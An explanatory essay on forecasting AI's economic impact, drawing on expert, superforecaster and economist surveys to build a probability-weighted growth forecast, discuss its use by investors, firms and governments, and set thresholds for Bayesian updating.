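Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The first row is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

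| AI's level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts therefore think AI has a 70% chance of being at least as important as electricity. The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among members who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. About three quarters of these members stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

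The answers are hard to reconcile with the panel's views on AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if they do agree, they do so by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20%, well below the 35% chance of level 9 or 10 by 2040. Some experts may expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without being AGI. Others may have been less careful with a question that nobody will score.

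Silver is more bullish than the panel, and even in his lowest case AI matters more than the internet. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he gave a 25% chance that AI will astonish everyone fairly soon, a 25% chance that it will do so over the next few decades, and a 50% chance that it will be "more important than the Internet or the automobile" without fundamentally changing how people live.

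### What a level might mean for output

Silver doesn't specify what increases tenfold from one level to the next. Suppose that it is the extra output after ten years and that level 8 corresponds to the 8.3% gain from matching the IT wave.

| Level | Extra output after ten years | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.83% | 0.08 points |
| 8 | 8.3% | 0.8 points |
| 9 | 83% | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 830% | 25 points |

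On this reading, Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.7% gain puts AI at about level 7, and a gain of 13.8%, which would match electricity's, puts it at level 8.2. The rise of 0.20 in the experts' mean is therefore about as large as the gap between IT and electricity, so it is more significant than it looks.

Because each level has ten times the impact of the one below it, the experts' average level of 8.06 also understates the average impact their probabilities imply. If an AI at level 8 has an impact of 1, level 9 has an impact of 10 and level 10 an impact of 100. The average impact is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or almost 14, which is higher than the impact of level 9. Four fifths of this average comes from the 11% chance of level 10.

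That figure is unsuitable for budgeting. Agriculture spread over thousands of years, so an economist can learn little from its importance about growth in any one decade. Nuclear weapons are at level 9 because of the damage they could do. The panel's answers are better evidence of how likely experts consider a very large effect than of how much output it would add.

### Asking economists about growth

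In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked directly about growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026), the sample included 69 academic economists, 52 AI experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

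- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It reviews research literature as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and its robots can work in any home or factory.

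Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast the economy overall and within each scenario. Economists gave a 14% chance to rapid, 47% to moderate and 39% to slow progress.

The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The 0.8-point gap between the respondents' forecast and the long-run figure happens to equal the estimated boost from IT, though the respondents may have been more optimistic about things other than AI.

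If progress is rapid and machines outperform people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. Economists expect this even though they think the share of adults in the labour force will fall from 62.6% to 55% by then, compared with 58% in their overall forecast. The lower share reduces workforce growth by about 0.2 points a year compared with the overall forecast, so output per worker would have to grow about 1.2 points a year faster, which is nearly the 1.3 points associated with electricity.

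In the rapid scenario, economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1.0% to 7.0%, so the median alone doesn't show how unsure they were. Those who expected little change cited the long delays after earlier inventions, an ageing population, trade conflicts, and shortages of energy and chips.

#### Disagreement about effects

Two economists can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how far AI will advance or about how a given level of AI will affect growth. Karger and colleagues could separate these causes because they asked for growth forecasts under each scenario. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the total variation in forecasts of 2030 GDP growth, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest must come from people's uncertainty about their own forecasts.

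Cunningham had argued the opposite, that economists disagree mainly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. The survey's result fits better with *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), which argues that debates about AGI are really disagreements about the history and future of technological change.

Better AI wouldn't change the economists' forecasts much. If their 2.5% is an average that includes a 14% chance of 3.5% growth, they must expect about 2.3% in the other scenarios. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then increase the average only to 2.9%. An economist who expected 10% growth under rapid progress would get a very different forecast from the same probabilities.

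Two people who both choose "rapid" may imagine different AI systems, so some of their apparent disagreement about effects could be disagreement about AI itself.

### Are the economists too cautious?

In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the superforecaster who blogs as Bayesian Investor suspects that many forecasts in the institute's closely related panel survey are too cautious by a factor of about ten. The blogger reports giving rapid progress a 49% chance and forecasting growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 in that survey. At that rate, the economy would be about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times as large at 2.5% a year.

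The blogger has three main objections. First, respondents relied too heavily on past growth rates. Second, the survey separates what AI can do from how quickly businesses adopt it, but capable AI could start companies staffed mostly by other AIs, and those companies would have no old procedures to change. Third, the researchers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry and only 30 took part. Those who expected the biggest changes may have been too busy to answer.

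The second objection is the most serious for any forecast based on earlier technologies. Most of the delay in electrification came from existing factories, and a new company with no human staff could avoid much of it. But the 32% figure also requires AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s, and growth on that scale would need enormous numbers of machines, power stations and mines. The third objection is plausible, but it doesn't explain why economists and superforecasters also expected 2.5%.

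The survey could also have biased people in the other direction. Even its slow scenario describes better AI than existed in 2025, so no scenario fitted the view that progress would stop. The range of scenarios, from useful assistants to superhuman machines, may also have encouraged respondents to give the faster ones more weight.

#### The scenarios at the end of 2026

With four years left until the scenarios' deadline, AI already fits all three in different fields. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. That is no longer true in mathematics, where AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results resemble the rapid scenario more than the moderate one.

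In programming, the evidence was between slow and moderate by the spring. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures how long a task takes a human expert and how often AI completes it. On May 8, 2026, it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take an expert about three hours 80% of the time. The expert panel was answering questions at the time, and its median forecast for the best model at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, a level AI had nearly reached with more than seven months to go.

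The physical requirements of the scenarios are harder to meet. The moderate progress scenario requires a robot that can use a dishwasher in any American home as quickly as most people. A proof doesn't show that AI can do this. An ability also counts in the survey only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a professional.

The 39% chance that the economists gave to slow progress now looks too high. Their growth forecasts may still be reasonable, because faster discovery in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon hospitals or builders will produce more.

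### A forecast with weights

A forecaster can combine this evidence by assigning a probability to each of several possible sizes of AI's economic impact. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Case | Weight | Added productivity growth per year | Weight × growth | Extra output in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks affected | 15% | 0.1 points | 0.015 | 1.0% ($0.3 trillion) |
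| Like the internet and other IT | 50% | 0.8 points | 0.40 | 8.3% ($2.6 trillion) |
| Like electricity | 25% | 1.3 points | 0.325 | 13.8% ($4.3 trillion) |
| AI automates much of research | 10% | 4 points | 0.40 | 48% ($15.1 trillion) |

The first case is Acemoglu's forecast, converted to labour productivity. The last case has no precedent in an advanced economy, but it would bring GDP growth to about 6.5%, which is within the economists' range for rapid progress.

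The median is 0.8 points, since the chance of a smaller effect is 15% and the chance of a larger one is 35%. The mean is the sum of the fourth column, 1.14 points. The last case contributes 0.40 points, about a third of the mean, even though it has only a 10% chance.

It is better to report the last case separately, because it contributes a third of the mean but falls outside the middle 80% of outcomes. Many forecasters would report that middle range, which here runs from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

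The mean depends heavily on weights that nobody can estimate well. Moving five percentage points of probability from the last case to the internet case lowers the mean to 0.98 points, and moving ten percentage points from the internet case to the last case raises it to 1.46. The median stays at 0.8 both times.

A forecaster could also use the expert panel's odds, giving 30% to the first case, 35% split equally between the internet and electricity, and 35% to the last case. The median would then be 1.3 points and the mean 1.8. But the panel ranked AI's importance to society by 2040, and some of its members may expect an AI as important as agriculture to take much longer to raise output.

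### What an investor, a firm and a government should do with it

A shareholder and a lender need different parts of the forecast. Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth nothing in the first case, $100 in the internet case, $160 in the electricity case and $600 in the last. Its average value, weighted by the probability of each case, is $150. A buyer who pays $150 pays a fair price but still has a 65% chance of losing money. At that price, the share is worth buying only for someone who can afford the loss and believes the last case has a 10% chance of happening.

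A lender gets back the same amount in the last three cases, so the 15% chance of the first case matters much more to the lender than the 10% chance of the last. If hyperscalers keep spending at the 2026 rate, they need about $1.04 trillion a year to earn a 10% return. In the first case, AI adds only $0.3 trillion to American output. Even if the rest of the world gained half as much relative to its GDP, the total would be under $0.8 trillion. The companies could then repay the loans only from their other businesses.

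A firm that uses AI can often ignore the last case. Suppose redesigning a department costs $1 million and saves $0.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million or $5 million in the four cases. The redesign saves more than it costs in every case but the first, so the managers don't need to agree on how likely automated research is. They still need to limit their losses if AI saves less than expected, for example by redesigning one team first and by avoiding long contracts.

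A government has to base its budget on one forecast but prepare for several. The four cases average about $3.9 trillion a year in extra output by the tenth year. If taxes take 17% of that, the government would collect about $670 billion a year. In the internet case, the most likely one, it would collect only about $440 billion, so if it had already committed to spending the average, it would be roughly $230 billion short.

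For the last case, a government can prepare measures that cost little unless AI displaces many workers, such as unemployment insurance, where spending rises only when people lose their jobs. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers. They estimated that in the rapid scenario retraining would raise labour force participation by one percentage point in 2030, much less than the fall they expected by 2050. A job guarantee had the support of 13.7% of economists, compared with 57.1% of the public.

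### Setting thresholds in advance

It is better to write down which results would change the weights before those results come in. A forecaster who interprets them only afterwards can make almost any result fit the original view, for example by reading weak productivity figures as the early dip of a J-curve and strong ones as the start of a boom. The thresholds here are suggestions for the end of 2027.

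| Observation | Latest figure | Raise the larger cases | Raise the smaller cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | Above 12% | Below 7% |
| Average US productivity growth over two years | 2.2% a year since late 2019 | Above 3% | Below 1.5% |
| Combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $131 billion (autumn 2026) | Above $300 billion | Below $180 billion |
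| AI's efficiency at choosing AI experiments, relative to the best human | 2.3 times (October 2026) | Above 20 times, with similar gains in a laboratory science | Below 5 times |

**Intensity of use.** If the share of hours assisted by AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach about 8% by the end of 2027. It would need to reach about 9% by that date to be on track for the expert panel's forecast of 18% by 2030. A share above 12% would mean that use was growing considerably faster than both the current trend and the panel's forecast.

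If productivity growth without AI is 1.5% a year, the four cases imply 1.6%, 2.3%, 2.8% and 5.5% once AI has its full effect. Two years of data are enough to detect growth of 5.5%, but not to distinguish 2.3% from 2.8%. A low figure should also be treated as weaker evidence than a high one, because firms may still be reorganising to use AI.

**Revenue against required income.** The run rate would reach about $260 billion if it doubled in a year. Even $300 billion is well short of the $1.04 trillion required. Revenue is a better guide to whether investors will get their money back than to how much output AI adds, so an investor should give this row more weight than a government does.

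**Automated research.** Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round of the panel on whether AI would speed up its own development. If AI's efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, it would pass 20 times the human level before the end of 2027. A test score alone shouldn't change the 10% much, since economists disagree mostly about AI's effects. Similar gains in chemistry or biology, where experiments can't run on a computer alone, would be much better evidence.

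To update the weights with Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each case's weight by the probability of the result in that case, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights add up to 100%. Suppose the chance of assisted hours exceeding 12% is 5% in the first case, 20% in the internet case, 40% in the electricity case and 80% in the last.

| Case | Weight now | If hours exceed 12% | If they don't |
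|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks affected | 15% | 3% | 20% |
| Like the internet and other IT | 50% | 35% | 56% |
| Like electricity | 25% | 35% | 21% |
| AI automates much of research | 10% | 28% | 3% |
| Mean added growth per year | 1.14 points | 1.85 points | 0.86 points |

Missing the threshold is also evidence, and it lowers the mean even if use has grown. The forecaster shouldn't treat the four observations as independent when repeating the calculation, because people who use AI for more of their work also tend to pay more for it. If hours and revenue both pass their thresholds, the second result should move the weights less than the first.
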